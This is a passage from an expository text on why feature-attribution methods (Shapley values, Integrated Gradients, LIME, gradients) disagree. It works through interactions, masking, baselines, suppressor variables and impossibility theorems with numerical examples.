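In the invented loan model from the first section, the refusal score was 0.9 with bankruptcy and debt both visible, 0.5 with only bankruptcy, 0.3 with only debt and 0.2 with neither. The interaction is therefore 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.3. Bankruptcy alone adds 0.3 and debt alone adds 0.1. There are three common ways to deal with the remaining 0.3:

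- A **pure** effect leaves it out, so bankruptcy gets 0.3 and debt gets 0.1.
- A **partial** effect splits it equally, which gives the Shapley values 0.45 and 0.25.
- A **full** effect gives all of it to each feature, so bankruptcy gets 0.6 and debt gets 0.4.

For any number of features, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \Delta(\{i\}) + \sum_{S \ni i,\ |S| \ge 2} w_S\, \Delta(S)$$

where $\Delta(\{i\}) = v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$, and the weight $w_S$ is 0 for pure effects, $1/|S|$ for partial effects and 1 for full effects. Only the partial effects are sure to add up to the difference between the prediction and the starting value. Full effects count each interaction once for every feature in it.

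Many familiar methods combine a masking rule with a weight. Removing a single feature gives a full effect with baseline masking. A partial dependence plot, which charts the model's average output as one feature varies, shows a pure effect with marginal masking. Shapley values are partial effects and can use any of the three masking rules. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight Shapley variants.

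### A worked example with four features

Herbinger and colleagues illustrate disagreement with the model

$$f(X) = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$$

$X_1$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. $X_4$ is normal with mean $X_3$ and variance 1, so it tends to be higher when $X_3$ is 1. The features are otherwise independent. The table shows explanations of the prediction at the point (1, 1, 1, 2), where the output is 3 + 1 + 4 = 8.

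| Calculation | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | $X_1$ and $X_2$ |
| Gradient×Input | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $X_4$ |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 | $X_4$ |
| Integrated Gradients from (1, −1, −1, 0) | 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 | $X_2$ |
| Pure effect, marginal masking | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | $X_4$ |
| Shapley value, marginal masking | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 | $X_4$ |
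| Shapley value, conditional masking | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.52 | 3.48 | $X_4$ |
| Full effect, conditional masking | 3 | 3 | 0.04 | 2 | $X_1$ and $X_2$ |

Nothing in the table is an estimate. $X_1$ ties for first place in two rows and has an attribution of zero in two others.

The two versions of Integrated Gradients differ only in the baseline. With the zero baseline, the slope for $X_1$ rises evenly from 0 to 3 along the line, so its average and the attribution are both 1.5. The second baseline already has $X_1 = 1$, so $X_1$ does not change along the line and its attribution is 0. $X_2$ moves a distance of 2, from −1 to 1, at a constant slope of 3, so its attribution is 6. Both results pass the completeness check, since the attributions sum to 8 for the first baseline, where the output is 0, and to 12 for the second, where the output is −4.

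The all-zero baseline describes a case that cannot occur, even though it looks more neutral, because $X_2$ and $X_3$ can only be −1 or 1. It is like an applicant who is halfway between owning and renting a home. The other baseline describes a possible case, but the straight line from it to the input still passes through values of $X_2$ and $X_3$ that no case has.

Changing the baseline can also reverse the sign of an attribution. If the baseline had $X_4 = 3$, Integrated Gradients would give $X_4$ an attribution of 2 × (2 − 3) = −2 instead of 4. If $X_4$ were an applicant's debt and the output a refusal score, the same debt would raise the score relative to an applicant with no debt but lower it relative to one with more debt.

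Conditional masking changes only the results for $X_3$ and $X_4$, because only those two depend on each other. Together they contribute $X_3 + 2X_4$ to the output, which has an expected value of 0 when both are hidden. If only $X_3 = 1$ is visible, the expected value of $X_4$ is 1, so the total is 1 + 2 = 3. If only $X_4 = 2$ is visible, $X_3$ is very probably 1 and its expected value is tanh 2, or about 0.964, so the total is about 4.964. With both visible, the total is 5. $X_3$ therefore adds 3 if it is revealed first and 0.036 if second, an average of 1.52. $X_4$ adds 4.964 if first and 2 if second, an average of 3.48. This moves $X_3$ from last place under marginal masking to second, narrowly ahead of $X_1$ and $X_2$.

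### The theorems

Herbinger and colleagues' first theorem covers two explanations, $\phi$ and $\phi'$, that use the same masking but different interaction weights, $w$ and $w'$. Subtracting one from the other cancels everything except interactions:

$$\phi_i - \phi'_i = \sum_{S \ni i,\ |S| \ge 2} (w_S - w'_S)\, \Delta(S)$$

A feature's pure, partial and full effects are equal if it has no interactions. In the example with marginal masking, $X_1$ has one interaction, worth 3, so its pure, partial and full effects are 0, 1.5 and 3. $X_4$ has no interactions, and all three of its effects are 4.

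If the features are independent, the typical size of the gap can be calculated from the variances of the interactions. The squared difference between full and pure effects, averaged over the data and summed over the features, equals the sum of these variances, each multiplied by the number of features in the interaction. The term $3X_1X_2$ has variance 9 and involves two features, so it contributes 18.

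Their theorem on masking holds the interaction weights fixed and compares conditional with marginal masking. The difference between the two explanations is itself an attribution, computed with the same weights on the function

$$\delta(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{marg}}\big[(r_S(X_{-S}) - 1)\, f(x_S, X_{-S})\big]$$

where $r_S$ is the ratio of the conditional to the marginal probability density of the hidden features. In words, the disagreement comes from how much more or less likely each stand-in value becomes once the visible features are known. If the features are independent, the ratio is always 1 and $\delta$ is zero. In the example, $\delta$ is 2 when only $X_3$ of the dependent pair is visible, 0.964 when only $X_4$ is visible, and 0 when both or neither are. Its Shapley values are 0.52 for $X_3$ and −0.52 for $X_4$, exactly the differences between the two Shapley rows in the table.

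Fumagalli and colleagues also prove when the masking rules give the same result. Marginal masking equals baseline masking if the model is linear and the baseline is each feature's average, and it equals conditional masking if the features are independent. With that baseline, all three are equal if the features are independent and the model is multilinear, meaning that it is a sum of products and no feature appears more than once in any product.

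The theorems suggest two separate causes, but these overlap under conditional masking. The example model only adds $X_3$ and $2X_4$, yet their interaction under conditional masking is 5 − 3 − 4.964 + 0 = −2.964. It is negative because the two features carry overlapping information, so revealing one adds less information when the other is already visible. The pure, partial and full effects of $X_3$ are therefore 3, 1.52 and 0.04. When features are correlated, the treatment of interactions can thus affect the explanation even if the model has no interactions.

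A simulation by Fumagalli and colleagues shows the same pattern in a more extreme form. The model is $2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, and the data contain a fourth feature that the model does not use. They raised the correlation between all four features from 0 to 0.5 and then 0.9, and explained the prediction at the point where every feature is 1. At 0.9, conditional pure effects were about equally high for all four features, at about 6.5 for $x_1$ and 6.4 for the unused $x_4$ when calculated from the formula. The full effects were tiny, at 0.14 for $x_1$ and zero for $x_4$, because when one feature is hidden, the other three already reveal almost everything about it. An analyst would therefore call $x_1$ decisive based on its pure effect but nearly irrelevant based on its full effect.

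Interactions can also change the sign of a word's effect in a trained network. Fumagalli and colleagues applied a language model fine-tuned on film reviews to the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect and positive partial and full effects, because it lowered the score on its own and raised it in combination with "bad" and "enjoyable". Its sign therefore depends on how much of those interactions an explanation assigns to it.

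### Baselines, preprocessing and display

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement between methods for neural networks. They simulated data in which they knew the contribution of every feature. The outcome in their first example is

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \text{noise}$$

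where $X_2$ has a mean of 2. They trained a network on 2,000 cases and explained its predictions for 1,000 more. Gradient×Input gave $X_2$ an average attribution of about 2, its average contribution measured from zero. Integrated Gradients with the feature averages as the baseline gave results centred on zero, because it measured how far each case was from the average. Someone looking at a bar chart for a case with $X_2 = 2$ would therefore see a long bar in one chart and no bar in the other. Plain gradients gave nearly every case an attribution of 1 for $X_2$, the slope of its effect. Koenen and Wright warn that somebody could use the choice of baseline to make a chosen feature look important or unimportant.

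Preprocessing can unintentionally change the baseline. Data scientists often standardise a feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that zero represents the average. Gradient×Input always uses zero as the baseline, so after standardisation it compares each case with an average case rather than one whose original value was zero.

Koenen and Wright tested the consequences with twelve features of equal strength and 200 repetitions. For each feature, they measured the correlation between its true contributions and its attributions across the test cases. Methods with a baseline of zero did increasingly badly when the features were not standardised and their effects were nonlinear. Setting the baseline to the feature averages largely corrected this. With standardised numerical features and one column per category, most methods agreed closely with the true contributions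 and with each other, but plain gradients, which measure slopes, did not.

In another test, the outcome depended on only 10 of 20 features, and the task was to identify those 10. Plain gradients did very well. Integrated Gradients from the average was the better method for measuring contributions, but it had clear weaknesses in finding the features that the model uses. When an important feature has its average value in a given case, its contribution relative to the average is zero, so it ranks below features that do not matter.

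Koenen and Wright conclude that their results contradict the disagreement problem, since most methods produce proportional explanations. But their correlations compare one feature across many cases, while Krishna and colleagues compared many features within one case. Suppose three people have values of 1, 2 and 3 on a feature with a coefficient of 1. A zero baseline gives attributions of 1, 2 and 3, and an average baseline gives −1, 0 and 1. The two sets are perfectly correlated, but the first person's attributions have opposite signs. In Koenen and Wright's own analysis of the COMPAS data, correlations for each feature across defendants were high (except for plain gradients), but the methods agreed little on how to rank the features for individual defendants. Their simulations included only additive effects and uncorrelated features, so they show that baselines alone can produce disagreement,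 but not that baselines matter more than interactions or dependence between features.

Other studies support the narrower point about baselines. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which switching Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline to an average baseline changed the sign it gave most features. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, also counts differences between settings of the same method as disagreement. For instance, changing the size of the hidden window can move the highlighted area.

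Readers can also misread the charts that display the results. In the user study *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), eight participants said that SHAP plots with inconsistent scales had misled them about the size of contributions. The software drew long bars even when every contribution was small, so a careless reader could mistake trivial features for strong ones. Inconsistent scales can also make two charts look different even if the numbers behind them are similar.

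### Estimation noise

Sampling methods also vary between runs, which can add to the disagreement between them. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) compared this variation in KernelSHAP and LIME. Patel trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, to predict whether people in a 1994 US census extract earned more than $50,000. For 120 people, Patel ran KernelSHAP three times and LIME five times with different random seeds.

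When each method was run twice on the same person, the median rank correlation between the runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. The median overlap in the top three features was 100% for both methods. Both correlations are far above Krishna and colleagues' threshold of 0.5, so noise of this size would explain little of the disagreement they found, but smaller samples would produce more noise.

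In the main experiment, Patel replaced each person's exact age with a typical age for their age group, while keeping the trained model fixed. Patel tried six versions, with 3, 5 or 10 groups of equal width or equal size. In the coarsest equal-width version, the model treated everyone under about 41 as 29. Across the six versions, LIME's age attributions varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as KernelSHAP's. Grouping ages moved KernelSHAP's age attribution by 2.4 to 59 times its own noise, but moved LIME's by more than its noise in only two versions. An analyst who ran LIME once before and once after grouping could mistake random variation for an effect of the grouping.

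Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, grouping the ages is equivalent to explaining the original model for a person of a different age against a comparison group with different ages. Both the input and the masking have changed, so a different attribution is expected, and KernelSHAP's larger response does not mean that it is less reliable. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8 percent of people, so checking the predictions would not have revealed the shift in the explanations.

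The comparison of noise also has limits. Some of LIME's extra spread may come from using fewer inputs. It used 5,000 per explanation, while KernelSHAP used 60,000 (1,500 sets of visible features, each combined with 40 background cases). Patel also tested only one feature, one dataset and one type of model.

Taking more samples reduces the noise in an estimate but not its bias. For example, conditional masking needs a model of how features depend on each other, and more samples will not correct the errors that a poor model introduces. Sarpong and Commey recommend comparing each method with a run of the same method that uses more computation before reporting a substantive disagreement, even when the two methods share a masking rule and a baseline.

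### Are the methods just answering different questions?

The worked example supports the reassuring view that methods disagree because each correctly answers a different question. Sarpong and Commey take this view of baselines. They consider it correct for a result to depend on the baseline, and object only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the only valid one.

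*GRANITE* describes disagreement as arising solely from masking and interactions, but this follows from its definition of disagreement. Herbinger and colleagues define two explanations as disagreeing if and only if they differ because of one of those two choices. They then prove theorems within this framework and use them to divide data into regions where the methods agree better. The definition does not establish that every conflict between real methods has one of these causes.

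Two methods can also disagree when features neither interact nor depend on each other, as in a linear model with independent features. In the four-feature example, the plain gradient gives $X_4$ an attribution of 2 and Gradient×Input gives it 4. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) offers another explanation for disagreement, which covers such cases. It shows that eight methods approximate the model with a linear function, but over different neighbourhoods of the input and with different measures of error. The plain gradient matches the model's slope in a vanishingly small region around the input, and SmoothGrad matches it over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients uses the line from zero to the input. LIME, KernelSHAP and the removal of single features use copies in which some features are set to zero.

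This account fits Krishna and colleagues' data, in which the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input agreed with Integrated Gradients. In each pair, the second method becomes the first as its neighbourhood shrinks towards the input. Han and colleagues used seven methods to explain 100 predictions of a neural network for life expectancy. The methods formed two clusters of similar explanations, one containing SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, and the other containing the remaining five.

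They also prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. Suppose the best linear approximation to the model is still off by $d > 0$ at its worst point. Then any linear explanation, however well it fits one neighbourhood, has a worst error of at least $d$ in another. This is because every linear function is off by at least $d$ somewhere, and one can pick a neighbourhood that contains that point. The theorem rules out a linear explanation that is accurate for every purpose, but it does not show that two neighbourhoods people would actually choose must conflict. The experiments are better evidence for such conflicts.

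LIME shows why neither account reduces to the other. Fumagalli and colleagues say that their framework does not fully cover LIME, because LIME weights altered copies by distance. In the four-feature example, if LIME tries every combination of features, replaces hidden ones with zero, and takes the number of hidden features as the squared distance, its attribution for $X_1$ is 1.58 with a kernel width of 3, 2.19 with a width of 1 and 2.95 with a width of 0.5. Narrowing the kernel moves the attribution smoothly from an equal share of the interaction towards all of it, though few users would think of the width as a setting for interactions.

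Integrated Gradients also fits the framework only partly. For the model $x_1^2x_2$ at the point (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the output of 1 is entirely an interaction. A Shapley value with the same baseline gives each feature one half. Integrated Gradients gives two thirds to $x_1$ and one third to $x_2$ because it accounts for the exponents. One could add this as another rule for dividing interactions. The general lesson would still hold, but the list of possible questions would be longer than the framework's nine combinations of masking and weight.

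In other cases, it is hard to name a sensible question that the method answers. For the model $x^2$, Gradient×Input gives $x \cdot 2x = 2x^2$, twice the model's output. This is wrong as a measure of how much $x$ contributed compared with zero. It is correct as the slope times the input, but that only restates the method's formula. Sarpong and Commey also list two image methods, guided backpropagation and Deconvnet, whose results depend too little on the model's learned weights. When researchers replaced the weights with random ones, the explanations changed less than they should have, so they can hardly be correct answers to a question about what the model learned.

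Even when a method answers a clear question, its users may not know what that question is. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), data scientists lack a clear understanding of what a Shapley analysis shows, and there is no standard way to turn the values into a statement about the model's behaviour. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), a review of business research that used SHAP or LIME, found that 97.8 percent of the papers interpreted attributions as the strength of an influence and 75.4 percent as its direction. One paper it quotes took positive SHAP values to mean that a variable has a "facilitative effect" on the outcome.

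The four-feature model shows why that reading is wrong. Each one-unit increase in $X_4$ raises the output by 2, yet the marginal Shapley value of $X_4$ is 4 when $X_4 = 2$ and −4 when $X_4 = -2$. The sign shows whether this case's value pushed the output above or below the average. Even a correct statement about the model would not show that the variable affects the outcome in the world.

*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more work on the foundations of explainability, describes a survey in which 44.1 percent of practitioners did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The reported percentages would fit a sample of only 34 people, so the exact share is uncertain. Still, most users probably would not notice that two charts labelled "feature importance" compare the same case with different references.

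Researchers also disagree about which question an explanation should answer. For a linear model with coefficients $w_i$ and continuous data, Han and colleagues want an explanation to return the coefficients. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad do this, but Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP do not. Koenen and Wright consider an explanation ideal if it is proportional to $w_i x_i$, the coefficient times the feature's value. Gradient×Input meets that standard, but the plain gradient does not.

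## What would make an explanation correct

In the first section, one explanation of the refused loan counted the bankruptcy towards refusal, and the other counted it against refusal. They may both be correct, because they may compare the applicant with different baselines. They contradict each other only if they make opposite claims about the same comparison, such as how the score changes when a particular masking rule hides only the bankruptcy. Running the model with the bankruptcy visible and again with it hidden by that rule would show which claim is false.

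Sarpong and Commey think that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That is fair for two exact calculations with different definitions. But few lenders have a preference about axioms. A lender wants to conclude something, for instance that the bankruptcy was a reason for the refusal, and a method can satisfy every axiom in its founding paper without supporting that conclusion. Whether it does depends on which of three things the conclusion is about:

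- **The model's function.** The claim is about what $f$ returns for particular inputs, including combinations of values that never occur.
- **The data the model learned from.** The claim is about how features relate to the target, the real outcome that the model predicts, such as default.
- **A stated decision.** The test is whether somebody with the explanation decides better than they would without it.

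### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) separate the first two standards in an argument about Shapley values. They trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left body mass index out of the model but included it among the features to be explained. Marginal masking gave it an attribution of zero, because the model ignores it. Conditional masking gave it a nonzero attribution, because it is correlated with features the model does use and therefore carries information about the model's predictions.

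Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the application, and they give a case for each side. The first is a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them in turn to their averages, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the marginal ranking. The experiment illustrates what marginal values mean, but its result was certain in advance. In a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $w_i$ is the coefficient and $\mu_i$ the average, which is exactly how much the output falls when the feature is set to its average.

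The other case is from biology. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Here the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. A Lasso model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, so an explanation that is strictly true to the model reflects which gene it picked, and that doesn't matter to a biologist choosing genes for the next experiment.

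### Suppressor variables

Conditional masking still does not guarantee that an important feature has anything to do with the target. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show this with suppressor variables. A suppressor variable is a feature unrelated to the target that helps prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Their simplest case, which they call Example B, is

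$$X_1 = Y - X_2, \qquad f(X) = X_1 + X_2$$

where $Y$ is the target and $X_2$ is independent of it. $X_1$ measures the target but is contaminated by $X_2$. The model adds $X_2$ back and recovers $Y$ perfectly.

Suppose $Y = 1$ and $X_2 = 5$, so that $X_1 = -4$. The output is 1. Gradient×Input gives $X_1$ an attribution of −4 and $X_2$ an attribution of 5, so the larger score goes to the feature that is unrelated to the target. If $X_2$ were 50, the attributions would be −49 and 50, and the output would still be 1. The table adds some other methods, for normally distributed data in which $Y$ and $X_2$ have a mean of 0 and variances of 1 and 25:

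| Method | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient×Input | −4 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | −4 | 5 |
| Shapley value, marginal masking | −4 | 5 |
| Shapley value, conditional masking | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

Conditional masking gives $X_2$ more than half the credit because $X_2$ is informative once $X_1$ is visible. If we see only $X_1 = -4$, we expect $Y$ to be about −0.15, but if we also see $X_2 = 5$, we know that $Y$ is 1. An explanation can therefore be true to the data in at least two ways. Chen and colleagues' version spreads credit among features that carry information about the output, alone or jointly, while Haufe and colleagues require each important feature to be related to the target by itself.

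They call this requirement the statistical association property. A method has the property if a non-zero attribution (a statistically significant one, where there is sampling error) always means that the feature and the target are statistically dependent:

$$\phi_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

According to Haufe and colleagues, the methods that fail include the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME, and Shapley values with marginal or conditional masking. Their list also includes partial dependence plots, counterfactual explanations, and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature and measures the loss of accuracy. Layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition, which pass relevance backwards through a network's layers, are on it as well. They also list pixel flipping, a removal score that many researchers use to evaluate explanations.

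Pattern, the last row of the table, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. It passes in Example B because the output equals $Y$, so $X_2$ gets a score of exactly zero. Haufe and colleagues cite two extensions to nonlinear models, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, but say that these have the property only under defined conditions.

Real suppressors rarely cancel noise this perfectly. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out a less tidy case, in which $X_1$ contains the target plus noise and $X_2$ contains only noise correlated with the noise in $X_1$. The best linear classifier has the weights

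$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $c$ is the correlation, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise, and $\alpha$ scales the weights to unit length. With the noise variances they use in their plots, 0.8 and 0.5, and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71. The suppressor therefore gets slightly more weight than the only informative feature. Permutation importance separates the two better. By their formulas, shuffling $X_1$ raises the squared error by 1.91 and shuffling $X_2$ raises it by 0.51. But 0.51 is not zero, and nothing in the number shows that $X_2$ merely removes noise.

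Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors are widespread in real data. They describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses age to judge whether a reading is high for that patient, which makes age a suppressor. Lighting could be a suppressor in photographs. It is less clear how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier simulation study, says the extent is hard to estimate and likely differs between fields. It recommends that researchers run simulations with realistic data from their own field.

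### Does the model use a suppressor?

The obvious reply is that the model does depend on $X_2$. With $X_1$ fixed, the output rises by 1 whenever $X_2$ rises by 1, and deleting $X_2$ would ruin the predictions. An attribution of 5, measured from a baseline of zero, is therefore correct as a statement about the function. It would be a mistake only to read it as a statement about the target.

Haufe and colleagues answer that Example B puts the idea of a model using a feature in doubt. The output equals $Y$, so it is statistically independent of $X_2$. They add that an intervention on $X_2$ would not change the output. This is true if the intervention happens in the world, where a change in $X_2$ also changes $X_1$ and the two cancel, but not if somebody changes $X_2$ in the input file and leaves $X_1$ alone. In the medical example, a patient's blood pressure usually rises with age, and the model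 accounts for that. If a nurse types 74 instead of 47, only the age changes, and the risk score is wrong.

Two people asking about the same patient and the same model can therefore need different explanations. Someone looking for the effects of typing errors needs an attribution that is true of the function, which should give age a large value. A doctor who wants to know whether age is a risk factor needs one that gives age a value of zero.

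Audits for discrimination are harder, because the auditor may need both kinds of information. Suppose a hiring test underestimates candidates from one group by ten points, and a model adds the ten points back for members of that group. An attribution true of the function will show that group membership affects the score, but it would show the same thing if the model had simply learned to favour the group. As Haufe and colleagues point out, a large attribution for a protected attribute does not reveal whether the model exploits the attribute or removes its influence from another input. To tell these apart, the auditor needs to know how the test scores came about, which is not in the model.

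The statistical association property also has a drawback that Haufe and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose two genes each take the value −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently, and a disease occurs exactly when they match. Neither gene alone is associated with the disease, although together they determine it. A method with the property must give both genes an attribution of zero. Yet Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary for scientific discovery, among other purposes, and their example is a disease caused by a complex interaction of unknown genetic factors. The exact case is rare, because in most real interactions the individual features have some association with the outcome. But a rule that excludes suppressors by testing features one at a time will also exclude features that matter only in combination.

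### What a complete attribution can hide

Truth about the model's function is a harder standard to meet than it might seem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that many attributions, even when calculated exactly, provide very little information about how a model behaves near the input.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, in effect, it can explain a sum of one-feature functions term by term. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with marginal masking have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the possible models form a moderately rich class, which neural networks easily do, and that the baseline is not confined to the small region around the input that the question is about.

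The core of the proof fits into an invented example with one feature, debt, in units of $10,000. An applicant owes 2 units, and the baseline is no debt. Two models give refusal scores:

- Model A returns 0 up to a debt of 1 and then rises by 1 per unit.
- Model B rises by 2 per unit up to a debt of 1 and then falls by 1 per unit.

Both models return 0 for no debt and 1 for the applicant. By completeness, debt gets an attribution of 1 in both models. Suppose the applicant asks whether paying off $5,000 would help. In model A the score falls from 1 to 0.5, and in model B it rises to 1.5. Anyone who sees only the attribution has to give the same answer for both models and will be wrong about one of them.

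Adding more features does not help because, by linearity, both models can gain terms for income or bankruptcy without changing the attribution for debt. If the baseline is an average over many cases, changing either function far from the applicant can make the averages match too.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result for any rule that turns attributions into a yes or no answer about local behaviour. Sensitivity is the rule's lowest probability of saying yes among models that have the behaviour, and specificity is its lowest probability of saying no among models that lack it. The theorem is that

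$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Guessing "yes" at random with probability $p$ gives a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$, which sum to 1. The attributions may fail to improve on random guessing in the sense that their sensitivity and specificity may sum to no more than this. The result applies to finding out whether a feature matters locally, whether the model relies on a spurious feature, and which changes would reverse a decision.

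Both quantities are worst cases, so the theorem does not show that attributions are useless for the typical trained network. Models A and B might be a rare pair, and only experiments can establish how often trained models resemble them. The attribution of 1 is exactly right about the difference between owing $20,000 and owing nothing, but it is a mistake to use it to answer a question about $5,000.

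The assumptions exclude several cases. In a linear model, Integrated Gradients gives $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - b_i)$, so anyone who knows the baseline can work out the coefficient if the feature differs from its baseline value. They also exclude conditional Shapley values, because these can credit one feature for another feature's term. The plain gradient isn't complete, and in the debt example its slope is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, so it distinguishes the two.

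The theorem is about attribution methods that have both completeness and linearity, which are compatible. It is not about disagreement between methods. In the debt example, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree perfectly, and neither can answer the applicant's question. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

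Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly, which here means running it once with a debt of $15,000. They found that repeated evaluations of this kind can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. This approach only works for people who have access to the model and know what they want to ask.

### When an explanation narrows down the model

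The plain gradient works in the debt example because there are only two candidate models. If the model could be any smooth function, knowing that its slope is 1 at the applicant's debt wouldn't help predict its output at a debt $5,000 lower, because the function could change direction in between. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) turns this into a general test. The test starts with all the models that the user considers possible and that make the observed prediction, then keeps only those that would also produce the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if, with some positive probability, the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample of inputs than the original set could.

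By this test, gradients are uninformative if the model can be any differentiable function, and SHAP and anchors are uninformative if the model can be any decision tree. Anchors explain a classification by a simple rule that most of the similar cases obey. These results still hold if a finite number of further explanations are added.

All three become informative when the user knows that the model is simple enough. For SHAP and anchors, a limit on the depth of the tree is sufficient. For gradients, the slopes and the curvature must be small. Suppose the applicant knows that the slope changes by at most 2 for each unit of debt. With a slope of 1 at the current debt, paying off half a unit must lower the score by at least

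$$1 \times 0.5 - \tfrac{2}{2} \times 0.5^2 = 0.25$$

The lender could therefore make the same gradient far more useful by also publishing a guaranteed limit on the model's curvature. Günther and colleagues suggest adding this kind of information. Their proofs are for tabular data. An explanation that is uninformative in their sense can still help a developer who is looking for bugs and will check each lead by other means.

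*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains an impossibility result for explanations that give each feature a separate number. The result applies even to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, which is nearly the opposite of the rich class that Bilodeau and colleagues assume. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes giving numbers to groups of features instead.

### The no free lunch theorem

Han and colleagues' theorem sets a limit on the same standard from another direction: however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, it fits some other one badly. The theorem makes no assumption about completeness, linearity or the type of data, and it holds for any class $\mathcal{G}$ of explanations, not only for the linear functions of the previous section. The error in the second neighbourhood reaches at least the worst error of the best member of the class:

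$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \ell(f, g, x)$$

Here $\ell$ is the error of explanation $g$ at the point $x$. Han and colleagues' proof uses the straight line from the explained input to the point where the explanation's error is largest as the second neighbourhood.

For example, suppose the model is $x^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and the explanation at $x = 0.5$ is the tangent $x - 0.25$. The tangent's error is $(x-0.5)^2$, which is at most 0.01 within a distance of 0.1. The best straight line for the whole range is the horizontal line $y = 0.5$, whose largest error is 0.5, so $d = 0.5$. At $x = -1$ the tangent is off by 2.25.

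The proof doesn't depend on how good the first fit is, so it doesn't show that a better fit in one place requires a worse one in another. The theorem concerns only the largest error, so the explanation might still be accurate along most of the line. If the model belongs to the class, $d$ is zero and the theorem doesn't imply any error.

That last case is the basis of Han and colleagues' criterion for choosing a method, which they call model recovery. If a model is simple enough for an explanation to copy it exactly, the method should return that copy. The criterion shows how methods that switch features between their actual value and zero can miss a feature's effect. For the model $\sin(x)$ at $x = \pi$, the output is 0 whether $x$ keeps its value or is set to zero. So LIME, KernelSHAP and single-feature removal all give $x$ an attribution of zero, although the model depends only on $x$.

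Model recovery doesn't settle which neighbourhood to use, and that choice can change which methods do best. Han and colleagues took 100 predictions of their life expectancy network, disturbed the features that each method ranked lowest, and measured how much the prediction changed. A smaller change meant the method had better identified the features that hardly matter. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, single-feature removal, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input did best. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Both tests measure how the same function behaves, but a lender who wants to know what happens if a field is blank should trust the first result, and one worried about small measurement errors should trust the second.

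### A separate criterion for each use

Haufe and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop designing an algorithm first and looking for uses afterwards. They argue that people use explanations to answer different questions. A regulator may want to know whether sex unduly affects hiring decisions, a physician whether a model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer which features can be dropped. No single explanation answers all three questions. Researchers can validate a method only against a definition of the right answer, and most methods come without one. LIME, for instance, has no definition of the correct features apart from the ones it selects. In their view, each use therefore needs its own formal problem and its own criterion of correctness.

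One proposed process has six steps: find out what users need to know, translate that into a formal problem, design a method to solve it, analyse the method mathematically, test it on data with known answers, and only then improve secondary qualities such as robustness.

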